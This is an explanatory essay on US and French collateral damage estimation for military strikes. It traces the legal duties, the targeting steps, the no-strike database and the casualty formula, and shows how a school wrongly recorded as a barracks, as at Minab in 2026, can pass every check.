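# Collateral damage estimation as a human check on military targets, and how automation can weaken it

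## The people and rules between a proposed target and a strike

Collateral damage estimation (CDE) is the procedure armed forces use to judge, before a strike, what harm it would do to civilians and civilian objects in or near the target. Before a planned strike, other people also check whether the intelligence about the target is right, whether the law allows the attack, and whether a commander with enough authority has approved it.

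A strike can go wrong for civilians in two ways. The attacker can hit the wrong object, such as a school recorded as a barracks, or hit the right object but misjudge who is near it, for example by missing a family that lives against the barracks' back wall. CDE mostly deals with the second error. It does much less about the first because the analyst measures outward from whatever object the earlier steps supplied, and will count pupils as soldiers if everyone believes their school is a barracks.

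The first error, misidentifying the target, is probably the more common cause of harm, and it is the one at issue in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the US military's rulebook for the procedure, attributes most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets. The claim appears in a footnote that cites "operational feedback" but gives no figures, so it is the military's impression of its own record rather than a measurement.

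### The US rulebook and its editions

Until 2009 the US military kept two documents, a manual for estimating damage and an instruction on protected places, both last issued in 2007. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) merged them and added standards for training and certifying analysts. A second edition followed in October 2012, and a third in December 2015 incorporated lessons from Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and the campaign against Islamic State. The 2015 edition is the fullest public account of the US method, but it is out of date, and it became public only through a freedom of information release.

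Defense Daily has named the next edition, which is classified, and another followed in May 2021. The newest one that outsiders can trace is dated 31 July 2024 and is cited in a footnote to a course syllabus for analysts from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026). None of these later editions is public, so outsiders know the US procedure as it stood in 2015 and cannot tell which steps have changed since.

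### The legal duties behind the checks

The checks are grounded in the law of armed conflict, whose first duty is distinction, meaning that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective in two parts. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Because circumstances change, a correct identification can become wrong. A school can become a lawful target if an army fills it with weapons, and a barracks stops being one if it becomes a school.

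The proportionality rule comes from Article 57 of the same treaty, among others. A commander must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. The legal test is what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, which is why the quality of the estimate matters so much.

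Article 57 also requires planners to take feasible precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define feasible precautions in the 2015 edition as those that are practicable given the information reasonably available at the time and all the circumstances, military and humanitarian. Planners must therefore do more when they have more time. A second look at the imagery may be feasible for staff planning next week's strike but not for troops under fire.

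The United States signed Protocol I but never ratified it. It accepts much of the treaty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they join. The 2015 edition includes all three duties as requirements of the law of war, but it cautions against reading the estimation method as evidence of what customary law requires. The United States regards the method as a policy for carrying out the legal duty to take precautions.

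The law does not set out a method for assessing the risk to civilians. Bagshaw, in *Reducing the humanitarian impact of the use of explosive weapons*, a 2017 compilation for the UN's humanitarian office, reported concerns about whether the rules give armed forces enough guidance on how to do this. Collateral damage estimation (CDE) is one attempt to provide a method.

### One target, from nomination to launch

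In this invented example, an army brigade may be storing rockets in a walled compound at the edge of a town. The sequence below combines the 2015 edition with the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing that became public as a court exhibit in *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*. Commands divide the work differently.

An intelligence analyst starts by asking what the place is and who uses it. Informants, intercepted signals and aerial video might all point to the compound. Watching it for long enough gives a pattern of life, which is a record of who is seen using it and when. Trucks at night and no children in the morning would fit a rocket store.

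An imagery specialist judges which walls belong to the compound and which to the neighbours, and whether anyone could be living in the outbuildings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want a trained imagery analyst to make the judgment about the outbuildings, but only "if time permits". A target developer then uses these findings to compile a file that gives the compound's name, coordinates, outline and stated function, and argues that losing it would hurt the enemy. The developer then nominates the compound as a target.

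After a target is nominated, people other than those who proposed it check whether the intelligence behind it is accurate. This review is called target vetting, and the Joint Staff described it as a collective effort of the intelligence agencies. The agencies examine the target's identity, location, function and significance, along with any civilian objects of concern. They also consider what intelligence they would lose by attacking, since a destroyed radio can no longer be monitored. They then vote and give advice on each target.

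Target validation checks that a target complies with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when the military may use force). Unlike vetting, which checks whether the target's file is accurate, validation assesses whether an attack would be lawful and useful if the file is true. If a file wrongly identifies a target as a rocket store, a validator will correctly conclude that rocket stores are lawful targets, and the error will remain.

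Staff also check the compound against the no-strike list, which records protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack unless their status changes. The US command responsible for the region keeps the list and must check targets against the latest version before an attack. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative can change an entry's status. If a clinic stands inside the compound, planners must record it as a separate facility and assume it is a clinic until someone confirms otherwise. These rules protect a building only if someone has listed it or spots it on the imagery.

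Next, a weapons planner, or "weaponeer", works out which weapon, fuze and aimpoint would do the required damage. A trained and certified CDE analyst then carries out the estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff syllabus sets out only five days of training, about 40 hours, of which 12 are practical exercises. The hours in the 2009 briefing's course outline also add up to 40. Graduates count as qualified, but they must still gain certification and learn the rules of engagement for their region.

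The method comes down to five questions, which run roughly like this in the 2015 edition:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
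5. Is that harm excessive for the advantage expected, and does the decision need to go to a higher command?

Positive identification (PID) is reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. In the 2009 briefing, the Joint Staff worded the first CDE question as "Can I PID the object I want to affect?" By 2015 the drafters had rewritten it to ask whether PID "has" been established, and explained that PID is not primarily the CDE analyst's responsibility. The analyst confirms that someone else has established PID, and stops the process if nobody has. This is sensible, since others hold the evidence, but it means the analyst takes the most important fact about the target largely on trust.

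Most of the analyst's work is on the middle three questions. The method has five levels, and the first has eight steps. At each level the analyst draws a collateral hazard area, the area around the target or aimpoint within which the risk to collateral objects is treated as unacceptable. A collateral object is any civilian or otherwise protected person, building or place that a strike might harm. If the area contains no collateral objects, the analysis can usually stop. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level and tries tighter restrictions on the weapon and how crews deliver it. If no restriction clears the area, the analyst calculates a casualty estimate, the number of civilian casualties expected from the strike.

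A military lawyer asks whether the compound meets the legal definition of a military objective, whether the expected harm is excessive, and whether the planners have failed to take a feasible precaution. The commander has to answer the fifth question. If the estimate of civilian casualties exceeds a threshold called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the strike needs approval at a higher level. According to the 2009 briefing, such a target normally went to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn both analysts and commanders against treating the estimate as "ground truth", and call estimates perishable.

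Checking therefore continues after approval. Staff make a positive identification (PID) while developing the target, and a pilot, drone crew or ground controller makes another just before the attack. For the second, they have to find the compound and be reasonably certain that it still matches the description in the file.

### When there is no time for the full procedure

All of that describes planned targeting, which the US military calls deliberate targeting. In dynamic targeting, forces find a target during operations and may have only a short time to act on it. The same basic questions apply, but fewer people may be available to ask them.

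Specialists can still take part when time is short. In the process the Joint Staff described for Afghanistan in 2009, whoever found a target contacted targeting cells at several headquarters. Staff there worked on the estimate and could consult the intelligence agencies. They briefed a commander, and the decision went back to everyone on the communications link.

When even that takes too long, the 2015 edition allows a "field" estimate. Certified analysts in an operations centre produce formal estimates. A field estimate is usually spoken, and typically comes from a forward observer, an aircrew or a joint terminal attack controller, the person on the ground who directs aircraft onto targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that can increase risk. They ask commanders to ensure that someone in the approval chain is a certified CDE analyst and that the call is recorded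 for later review. They do not normally authorise field use of the fourth level of analysis, which involves the most detailed work on weapon effects.

Other safeguards have limits too. Forces need not move a protected place from the no-strike list to the target list before striking it if troops are taking fire from it, or if the strike is urgent and intelligence confirms the place's military use. The 2015 edition does not require an estimate for tank guns, machine guns or most aircraft cannon, though the legal duties still apply. The procedure also states that its method should not be the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target.

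This time pressure is more real in some cases than in others. Troops under fire cannot wait. In other situations a commander can make time, and Bagshaw recommends doing so by keeping a distance, being patient, and avoiding having to decide in a split second.

### The French version

France, a party to Protocol I, uses nearly the same method. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), published by CICDE, the French forces' joint doctrine centre, describes it as fully interoperable with the US and NATO procedure. Before any estimate begins, the target must be a lawful military objective, positive identification (PID) must be complete, and the attack must comply with the rules of engagement and the command's intent. The estimate then has five levels, each assigned to a particular rank of decision-maker, so a riskier strike needs more senior approval.

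The French defence staff also sets the risk to civilians that the first four levels tolerate, and can change it from one theatre to another. CICDE gives 0.1, 1 and 10 percent as examples, a hundredfold range. This is a policy choice that analysts working through the steps must take as given. CICDE describes the method as decision support and denies that it restricts anyone, but also warns that an authority who fails to follow the procedure could face severe military or criminal penalties.

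### Why separate people do separate checks

The work is divided partly because few people can read imagery, calculate blast effects and also give legal advice. Another reason is motive, since someone who has spent weeks building the case against a compound is badly placed to notice that the case is weak.

The stronger reason for making checks independent is how errors combine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one reviewer misses one bad identification in ten. A second reviewer with the same miss rate, working from unrelated evidence, would cut the misses to about one in a hundred. But if the second reviewer reads the same file and believes it, the pair still miss nearly one in ten. An independent check uses different evidence or different people from the step it checks, so that one error does not make both fail. It is easier to bring in different people than to find different evidence,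 but new people help less when they all rely on the same record.

By that standard, the US chain as of 2015 is uneven. Vetting brings in new people, but not necessarily new evidence. The CDE analyst relies on other people's identification of the target. The no-strike list is kept in the Modernized Integrated Database, the national database where the military also records that a protected site has become a target. One wrong entry can therefore mislead both the people proposing a strike and the people checking it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff try to compensate by making accurate identification the "inherent responsibility" of everyone from commanders to weapons operators. That gives each of them standing to object, but it also lets each assume that someone else has checked. The last identification before launch can draw on new evidence because someone may be looking at the site itself, but from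 the air a school and a barracks can both look like long, low buildings around a yard.

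## Confirming what a building is: imagery, outlines and records

A CDE analyst starts at Level 1, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call the most important and complex step of the method. The analyst determines which structure is the target, where its edges are and what is nearby, and every later level reuses these findings. The details come from the 2015 edition because later editions are not public.

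Level 1 has eight steps:

1. Confirm that someone has positively identified the target. If nobody has, the process stops.
2. Mark the target's location and outline on an image, and work out what each part of it is for.
3. Confirm that the target has passed validation and that the rules of engagement allow an attack. If not, the process stops.
4. Ask whether the target is "dual-use", meaning that it serves civilians as well as the military, or that civilians run it.
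5. Draw a collateral hazard area around the outline, wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory.
6. Find every collateral object inside that area, including any human shields, and work out what each one is.
7. Check whether the target or a neighbour could release a chemical, biological or radioactive plume. Paper mills and fertiliser plants count, as well as nuclear power stations.
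8. Check whether an attack could cause flooding, uncontrollable fire or toxic releases with serious effects on health or the environment.

If the target passes every step and the hazard area contains nothing civilian, the analyst rates it "CDE 1 Low", and crews may attack it with nearly any conventional weapon. Any other valid target is rated "CDE 1 High" and needs more analysis.

A wrong identification can produce the safest rating on this scale. Suppose a target's file describes an isolated school as a barracks. The analyst draws the hazard area outward from the school's walls and finds no houses or clinics in it. The rating is CDE 1 Low, because steps 5 and 6 cover the target's surroundings and don't count the pupils inside.

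The first four steps therefore have to catch a misidentified target. Step 3 helps little, because it compares the file's description with the rules. Step 4 comes closer, because the analyst must say whether civilians staff or operate the place. A "yes" makes a casualty estimate compulsory, and everyone inside then counts as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise. But an analyst whose file describes a barracks has no reason to say yes. That leaves the first two steps, the identification and the outline, to catch the error.

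### Who is responsible for the identification

The CDE analyst only has to confirm that someone else has made the positive identification (PID), and the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not list any evidence the analyst must see. A line in the target file recording the identification would probably satisfy the rule.

The standard of certainty is also vaguer than it was. The phrase "reasonable certainty" comes from the definition the Joint Chiefs of Staff used in 2009. Their 2015 definition lists ways of identifying a target, such as visual recognition and electronic sensors, but does not state how sure anyone has to be. Regional commands set their own requirements.

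The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, which may change how commands confirm what a building is. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text, and the Los Angeles Times carried its findings in June 2026 in *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. According to that report, an updated section advises commands to consider criteria for positive identification, but the doctrine also makes target vetting, where other analysts could dispute a building's function, an "optional process". One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for attacks planned for the first day of a campaign, but that describes good practice rather than a rule.

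Separating identification from estimation is reasonable, since a second identification from imagery alone could be worse than one that draws on intercepts and informants' reports. But it means the analyst, who may be the last person to study a recent image of the site closely, is mainly looking at the neighbouring buildings. Step 6 requires a search of the imagery for protected buildings missing from the no-strike list, but step 1 requires no similar search for signs that the target itself is a school.

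Step 2 partly fills this gap. It calls for identifying the function of each part of the target, and one stated purpose is to avoid hitting protected buildings inside military sites. But target developers normally supply the target's outline. If they drew a single outline around a base and a neighboring school, an analyst who accepts it is treating the school as part of the base.

### Telling a school from a barracks

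The 2015 edition lists no visual signs that distinguish a school from a barracks, and leaves the judgment to trained imagery analysts. The two can have the same shape, so most of the useful signs come from how people use the buildings.

Walls and entrances are a good first check on what a building is used for. A barracks usually shares a perimeter with the rest of its base, and its doors open onto the base's own roads. A school needs an entrance that children and parents can reach without passing through a military checkpoint. A new wall between a building and the base, together with a new gate onto a public street, is therefore strong evidence that the building's use has changed, but weaker evidence of what the new use is, because an army might also wall off an ammunition store or a clinic.

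Slides, swings and brightly painted games in the yard suggest that young children use the building. A football pitch or a basketball court is weaker evidence, since soldiers play sports too. An analyst would also look for things that a working barracks tends to have and a school does not, such as guard posts, rows of military vehicles or an obstacle course.

Daily movement is probably the best evidence of what a building is. Children arrive at a school within a short period in the morning, fill the yard at breaks and leave together. The school is quiet at night and on weekly days off, and may be empty for weeks in summer. Soldiers who live in a barracks are there in the evening and overnight. Planners also use this pattern of life in other parts of the process, and establishing it takes many observations.

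A single overhead image cannot show the daily movement of children that suggests a building is a school. Many imaging satellites cross a place at about the same local time each day, so if that time falls during lessons, the yard may look empty in every picture. Images taken during school holidays show none of this movement either. The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels about 30 centimetres across, so a child appears as only one or two pixels. Military sensors can do better, and drones can watch for hours, but neither can see through a roof to tell desks from bunks. Someone who expects a barracks can also explain away much of the remaining evidence, reading a court as a place for soldiers to exercise and a wall as extra security.

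Evidence that is easier to get, such as a street map, a school's website or the word of someone who lives nearby, may be enough to establish what a building is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require commands to seek information about protected places from allies, other agencies and the host nation. But if the war is against the country where the building stands, there may be no host government to ask.

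In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff set a default rule that any structure whose function remained unknown was a protected object, in the less sensitive of two categories. The 2015 category list does not contain that rule. The drafters noted only that they had updated the category tables, and outsiders cannot tell whether a later edition restored it.

Narrower protections remained in 2015, including the presumption in favour of a clinic or school inside a base. Analysts were also not allowed to ignore a structure because it was small, unless it was clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a building with no roof.

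Even the 2009 default protected only buildings whose function an analyst had marked as unknown, so it did not protect a school that someone had confidently recorded as a barracks.

### How old the picture may be

Commands should use imagery no more than 90 days old for a collateral damage estimate. In the 2015 edition, the joint force commander (the officer in charge of the operation) or a formally designated representative may extend this limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change in the nearby collateral objects. A lack of imagery less than 90 days old does not by itself rule out a strike, but the analyst must present the added risk to the commander.

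The 2009 wording stated that imagery "will not be older than 90 days", which is firmer than the "should" in the later text. But it was looser about extensions, because it raised the limit to 180 days whenever there were no indications of change, without naming anyone who had to approve this.

The exception has the same problem in both editions. Staff may use an older picture if nothing indicates a change, but a newer picture is one of the main ways to learn about a change. If nobody has looked at the site for five months, there will be no indications even if it has changed. The condition is a useful check only if other intelligence has covered the site since the older picture was taken.

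A more serious weakness is that the rule covers only images. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the 90-day and 180-day limits do not imply a standard for refreshing intelligence databases or the annotated graphics that accompany an estimate. An analyst can therefore comply fully by laying a ten-year-old outline and label over last week's image. The new image helps only if the analyst compares it with the old description and takes any mismatch seriously.

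Imagery no more than 90 days old probably shows most conversions, since new walls, gates and playgrounds stay visible for years. It is less useful for judging how people use a place, because an 80-day-old image viewed in September may show a school during its summer break.

### How a building gets onto the no-strike list

Staff at the regional command begin the no-strike list by searching the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) for facilities with a core set of protected category codes. Each facility in the database has a five-digit code for its function, and codes that start with 496 cover civilian schools.

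The 2015 edition divides protected facilities into two categories. Category I contains the most sensitive:

- embassies and other diplomatic property
- religious, cultural and historical sites, including cemeteries
- the property of international and non-governmental organisations
- medical facilities, whether civilian or military
- civilian schools, universities and nurseries
- refugee camps
- prisons and prisoner-of-war camps
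- plants whose destruction could release toxic pollution
- dams and dikes that hold back water from civilian areas
- sites that support human spaceflight

Category II covers many other civilian facilities, including homes, markets, stadiums, banks, power and water supplies, police stations and food stores. It also includes family housing on military property, so a building can belong to an army and still count as protected.

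A search by function finds only places that someone has coded correctly, so it will miss a school coded as a barracks. Staff must later compare the no-strike list with the target list whenever either changes, looking for places that appear on both, but this check also misses the school because it appears only on the target list.

In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff encouraged commands to automate the search, and reasoned that an authority who approved the codes and the automated process had also approved the resulting list. This means a list could be approved without anyone reading it. Automation saves a great deal of work and keeps the list up to date with the database, but it also copies the database's mistakes onto the list.

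Military units, allies and other government agencies can nominate buildings that the search misses, usually through a web portal, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff also expect information by phone, fax, email and personal visit. A useful nomination gives precise coordinates, the building's perimeter, the number of people there and, if known, their working hours. The organisation responsible for that type of facility then checks the code, under the supervision of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The DIA also looks for duplicate records, mismatched names and coordinates that only mark the centre of a city. If a building is in danger, the command may add it before verifying it.

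All these checks start from an existing entry. They can find a warehouse wrongly nominated as a school, or a school plotted on the wrong street, but they are much less likely to find a school that nobody nominated.

If a target list exists, analysts use it to decide where to look first, which is sensible because missing a school is most dangerous in those places. Without a target list or some other defined search area, they work through cities by importance and size, starting with the national capital and ending with towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

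Entries can then go a long time without being reviewed again. The 2009 edition required commands to update the list at least once a year. The 2015 edition calls for frequent reviews but sets no minimum frequency, and it allows reviewers to check only additions and deletions, on the grounds that someone has already verified the original entries. This assumes that a building's function stays the same after verification.

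Removing a building from the no-strike list takes more paperwork. If soldiers take over a school, staff keep the school's existing database record and add a second one with a military code. They remove the school from the list and record the time and reason. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend periodic reviews afterward. If the school shows no sign of returning to its old use after 12 months, commands should arrange to delete the protected record and keep only the military one. Analysts are supposed to keep monitoring the site, but if the soldiers leave and lessons restart after that, the school's protected record may no longer be there to restore.

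The instruction has no equivalent timetable for a building that entered the database as military and later became civilian. Someone has to notice the change and nominate the building.

A school inside a base goes on the no-strike list with its own outline and record, while the rest of the base goes on the target list. The two records may share an identification number. If they do, a category code, a short suffix and usually a name distinguish them, so a planner who copies only the number has not specified which building to attack.

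### Why the records go out of date

According to the Los Angeles Times, MIDB dates to the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. FedTech (2019) reported that it did not let several partners work on one problem at the same time, and that military intelligence reached troops through dozens of systems.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reviewed plans to replace MIDB. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) describes MIDB as "unable to meet current needs". The replacement is the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which the DIA began developing in 2018 to collect and combine far more kinds of data. GAO also found that the DIA had not planned adequately for regular contact with the people who supply and use the intelligence. This is a practical weakness in a record of what buildings are, because suppliers are the people most likely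 to know that a barracks has closed.

The date for replacing MIDB with MARS has slipped. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, reported that MARS should fully replace MIDB in 2025. Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* gave early 2026 as the date for full capability and said DIA would then retire MIDB. According to the Los Angeles Times, both systems were in use by June 2026, the full move to MARS was years behind schedule, and the April 2026 doctrine still treated MIDB as the authoritative source.

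The records can be badly out of date. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for places that had been a low priority, such as Syria, was 10 or 20 years old, according to one unnamed former senior intelligence official. Some staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. The official's account is better evidence that very old entries existed than of how common they were.

The second episode better shows the scale of the problem. Starting in 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, intelligence staff worked to update several thousand outdated targets there using new satellite imagery and other intelligence. Updating the critical information took more than a year.

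If "several thousand" means 4,000 targets and the work took 400 days, staff updated 10 a day. Keeping those 4,000 records within the 90-day limit that applies to imagery would mean updating about 44 a day, without a break, for one country. The target count and the number of days are both guesses, but the gap between the two rates is wide enough that better estimates probably wouldn't change the conclusion. Staff working manually can refresh the records for a crisis that planners see coming a year ahead, but they cannot keep every possible target current.

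Better software should reduce the typing, but outdated software is only part of the problem. At least two of the systems in which analysts write remarks about imagery have historically not been connected to the targeting database. An analyst could interpret a new image correctly and write down what it shows without changing the record that planners use.

### A walled-off building, worked through

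In another version of the invented example, the compound at the edge of a town where an army brigade may be storing rockets has a long building in its north-east corner. The building was a barracks block when an analyst first recorded the compound. Four years ago the army gave it to the town, which built a wall around it, opened a gate onto the street and turned it into a primary school. The database still has a single outline around the whole compound and lists its only function as military storage.

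Whether the analyst finds the school depends on what else has gone wrong:

| Situation | Where the error can surface | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| The image is recent, but the outline predates the wall | Step 2, when the old outline crosses a wall and takes in a second gate | Return the outline to the target developers and ask an imagery specialist what the building is for |
| The image also predates the wall | The picture holds no clue, but its date should raise a warning at step 6 | Request a new image, or present the added risk to the commander |
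| The school has a no-strike entry with coordinates in the town centre | Step 6, if the analyst sees a likely school with no entry at that spot | Search the database by name and ask for a correction |
| A specialist sees the wall but takes the school for army offices | Step 2 or 4, if a map or the pattern of life disagrees | Ask for observation that covers a school morning |
| The army has left, and the whole compound is now a school | Step 1 or 2, if someone questions the original identification | Ask who identified the target, when and from what evidence, and stop if there is no good answer |

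The first case is the most hopeful. Once someone recognises the school, it gets its own outline and becomes a collateral object. The rocket store can remain a lawful target, but the analyst must rate it CDE 1 High and continue to the later levels of the assessment. There, planners might choose a smaller weapon or attack at night, when the classrooms should be empty.

The last case is much harder because the site has no boundary between a military part and a civilian part for the analyst to notice, and its walls match the record. The only clues are in how people use the site, and the analyst has to doubt an identification that someone else has already approved.

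An analyst who finds that nobody can support the identification has grounds to halt the estimate. The analyst can also nominate the building for the no-strike list, and the command can add it before anyone has verified it. But the analyst normally cannot change the building's status alone. A written comment will help only if it reaches someone who can change it, and a 2019 comment about the Minab site went into a tool with no link to the targeting database.

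## Estimating how many civilians a strike would harm

When a target is rated "CDE 1 High", the analyst uses levels 2 to 5 of the method to work out whether a strike could spare the civilians nearby and, if not, how many it would probably harm. The account below follows the 2015 edition because the later ones are not public. The Pentagon says that in 2018 it stopped using the casualty threshold at the end of the process, so at least one part of the method has changed since that edition.

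### Drawing the hazard area

The first four levels repeat one procedure. The analyst looks up a distance called the collateral effects radius, beyond which the military accepts the remaining risk to civilians. The analyst then measures that distance outward from the target's outline, or from an aimpoint, to get the collateral hazard area. An area with no collateral objects rates "low". If the rating is "high", the analyst moves to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the strike usually shrink the radius.

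The radius covers the reach of the weapon's most dangerous effect, which may be fragments, debris or blast, plus an allowance for inaccuracy. That allowance combines the distance by which weapons tend to miss the aimpoint with the distance by which the recorded coordinates may be off. Each figure is large enough to cover 90 percent of cases, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff combine them like this:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

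With invented errors of 6 and 8 metres, the total is 10 metres. The people who compile the tables then round the radius up.

"Location error" here means that the coordinates for the right building are slightly off. The radius does not account for coordinates that belong to the wrong building.

### From Level 2 to Level 4

At Level 2 the analyst assumes that crews will use guided weapons but does not yet choose a warhead, so the radius is based on the guided weapon with the widest effects. The analyst can measure it from the outline of the whole site, which is useful before anyone has chosen aimpoints, or from each aimpoint separately. A base with a school just outside its fence might fail when measured from the outline but pass when measured from the aimpoints, if they are all on the far side of the base. When a site has several aimpoints, the worst result sets the rating for the whole site.

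Level 3 covers a particular warhead and how it will detonate. The analyst measures the distance to the nearest collateral object and compares it with the radius for that weapon. Analysts first assess unguided bombs and artillery at this level, because Level 2 does not cover them. If the area contains an outdoor gathering place, such as a market or a stadium, the analyst must estimate casualties.

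At Level 4, the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors. The weapon must generally explode inside the target building or underground, so that walls or earth absorb the fragments. The main remaining danger is that the blast damages a neighbouring building and injures the people inside. The analyst therefore has to judge how strong these buildings are, and may use an average value if a building's construction is unknown.

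The analyst can base Level 4 on the nearest building, on the weakest one, or on each building separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the choice can change the later casualty estimate. They ask analysts to use the approach that best fits the situation, apply it consistently and tell the commander what they assumed. They also exclude cluster munitions from Level 4 and strongly discourage unguided bombs and artillery at that level.

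The assumption that people are indoors holds for a school during lessons but not at break, when the pupils are in the yard. Analysts are supposed to count people outdoors if intelligence can predict their presence, and the 2015 edition gives rush-hour traffic and a football match as examples. Analysts can predict break time just as well, but only if they know that the building is a school.

Each extra restriction also has a military drawback. A smaller warhead may fail to destroy the target, and a required direction of approach may take an aircraft over air defences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask commanders to balance the risk to civilians against the risks to the mission and to their own forces. An analyst who wants a different weapon must discuss it with the weaponeer.

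### How much risk a "low" rating allows

At Levels 1 to 3, the published threshold is a less than 10 percent chance of a serious wound, meaning one that incapacitates the person and needs treatment at a medical facility. The calculation assumes a standard person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. The published thresholds include no separate figure for children.

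The Level 4 threshold is 1 percent, but it concerns damage to buildings, so it is not simply ten times stricter. One passage defines it as a limit on the share of a structure that blast may damage, while others define it as a limit on the probability of such damage. The public text does not make clear which definition the tables use.

A strike rated "low" can still carry considerable risk when many people are just outside the hazard area. Suppose ten people are standing there, each with a 9 percent chance of a serious wound. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one serious wound is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61 percent. The real risk would usually be lower, since it falls with distance and the radii are rounded up. But the analyst could correctly rate this strike "low" without estimating casualties.

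Scientific knowledge was also incomplete at Level 4. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown by blast, although operational experience had shown that such debris was a significant hazard.

### The casualty formula

Analysts estimate casualties at Level 5 if no earlier level clears the hazard area. They must also do so if the target is dual-use, if civilians are there as human shields against their will or without knowing it, or if the strike could release toxic material and planners cannot prevent it.

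For each affected building, the formula has two steps:

affected area = length × width × number of floors × fraction affected

casualty estimate = (affected area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The fraction affected is the share of the building inside the relevant radius, and the analyst estimates this share to the nearest 5 percent. The number of people per 1,000 square feet depends on the building's use and on whether the strike happens by day, by night or during a special event such as a religious holiday.

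The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area who are likely to become casualties, and is either 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for people outdoors and for the occupants of a dual-use target. For a neighbouring building, it is 1.0 if any part of it lies within the inner half of the radius and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it.

The term "casualties" covers the injured as well as the dead. The 2009 Joint Staff briefing includes the question of how many people the attack will injure or kill. Public discussion often treats the result as a number of deaths, which makes strikes sound deadlier than the estimates indicate.

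The analyst adds up the casualty estimates for the buildings at each time of day, then adds any human shields and any casualties specialists expect from toxic releases. This excludes people who volunteered as shields, because the United States regards them as taking part in the fighting. Finally, the analyst rounds the total up to a whole number.

Take the invented compound from earlier, where a school shares a site with a rocket store. All the figures here are invented too. The school has two floors, each 40 metres by 15, which makes 1,200 square metres or about 12,900 square feet. At 20 people per 1,000 square feet, it holds about 258 people during the day. Suppose half the building lies inside the radius around the rocket store, and part of that half is close enough for a casualty factor of 1.0:

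(12,900 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) × 20 × 1.0 = 129 casualties

Suppose planners move the aimpoint slightly, so that the radius still covers half the school but only the outer half of the radius reaches the building. The casualty factor falls to 0.25, and the estimate drops to 33. So a shift of a few metres could cut the estimate by three-quarters, although the real danger would change much more gradually. If the school is empty at night, the estimate for a night strike is zero.

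The population figures are also rough. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces population tables, and regional commands are responsible for the ones they use. The table in the 2015 edition is blank. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the densities as standard maximums, so they should often overstate how many people are inside. "Day" normally lasts from before sunrise until after sunset, so a school may count as full long after the pupils have left. A command can use pattern-of-life evidence instead, but that refined estimate is valid only while someone keeps the evidence and the target's positive identification (PID) up to date.

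Old population data can make casualty estimates too high or too low. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that planners had used historical census figures, which he believed were very old and gave the models a built-in bias. People move during a war, so peacetime figures may be far too high for a neighbourhood that has emptied and far too low for one sheltering displaced families.

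### The same building with a different label

The formula is much more sensitive to what the record says a building is than to most of the measurements. This is how the invented school fares under three descriptions:

| Description in the record | Calculation | Daytime estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A school beside the target, with half the building inside the radius | (12,900 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) × 20 × 1.0 | 129 |
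| A dual-use target, entirely inside the radius, with no intelligence on who is there | (12,900 × 1.0 ÷ 1,000) × 20 × 1.0 | 258 |
| A purely military target | None for the occupants | 0 |

In the last row, the same children are in the same classrooms, but the school is treated as a military target, and the method does not count a military target's occupants as civilians. The analyst may carefully estimate civilian harm in any nearby homes and still count nobody in the school.

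Checking the arithmetic will not reveal that a school has been wrongly recorded as a barracks. An estimate of zero civilians harmed looks the same for that school as for a real barracks, and a second analyst who repeats the calculation from the same record will get the same answer. Better weapon data would not help either, because the error is in how the building was classified.

A calculation could allow for a wrong label. If planners thought there was a 2 percent chance that the supposed barracks was a full school, and the weapon would affect the whole building, the expected number of civilian casualties would be 0.02 × 258, or about 5. The published method has no such step, because it treats identification as a yes-or-no question. Planners would find it hard to justify a figure of 2 percent in practice, but even a rough figure would show the commander that the estimate of zero depends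 on the label being correct.

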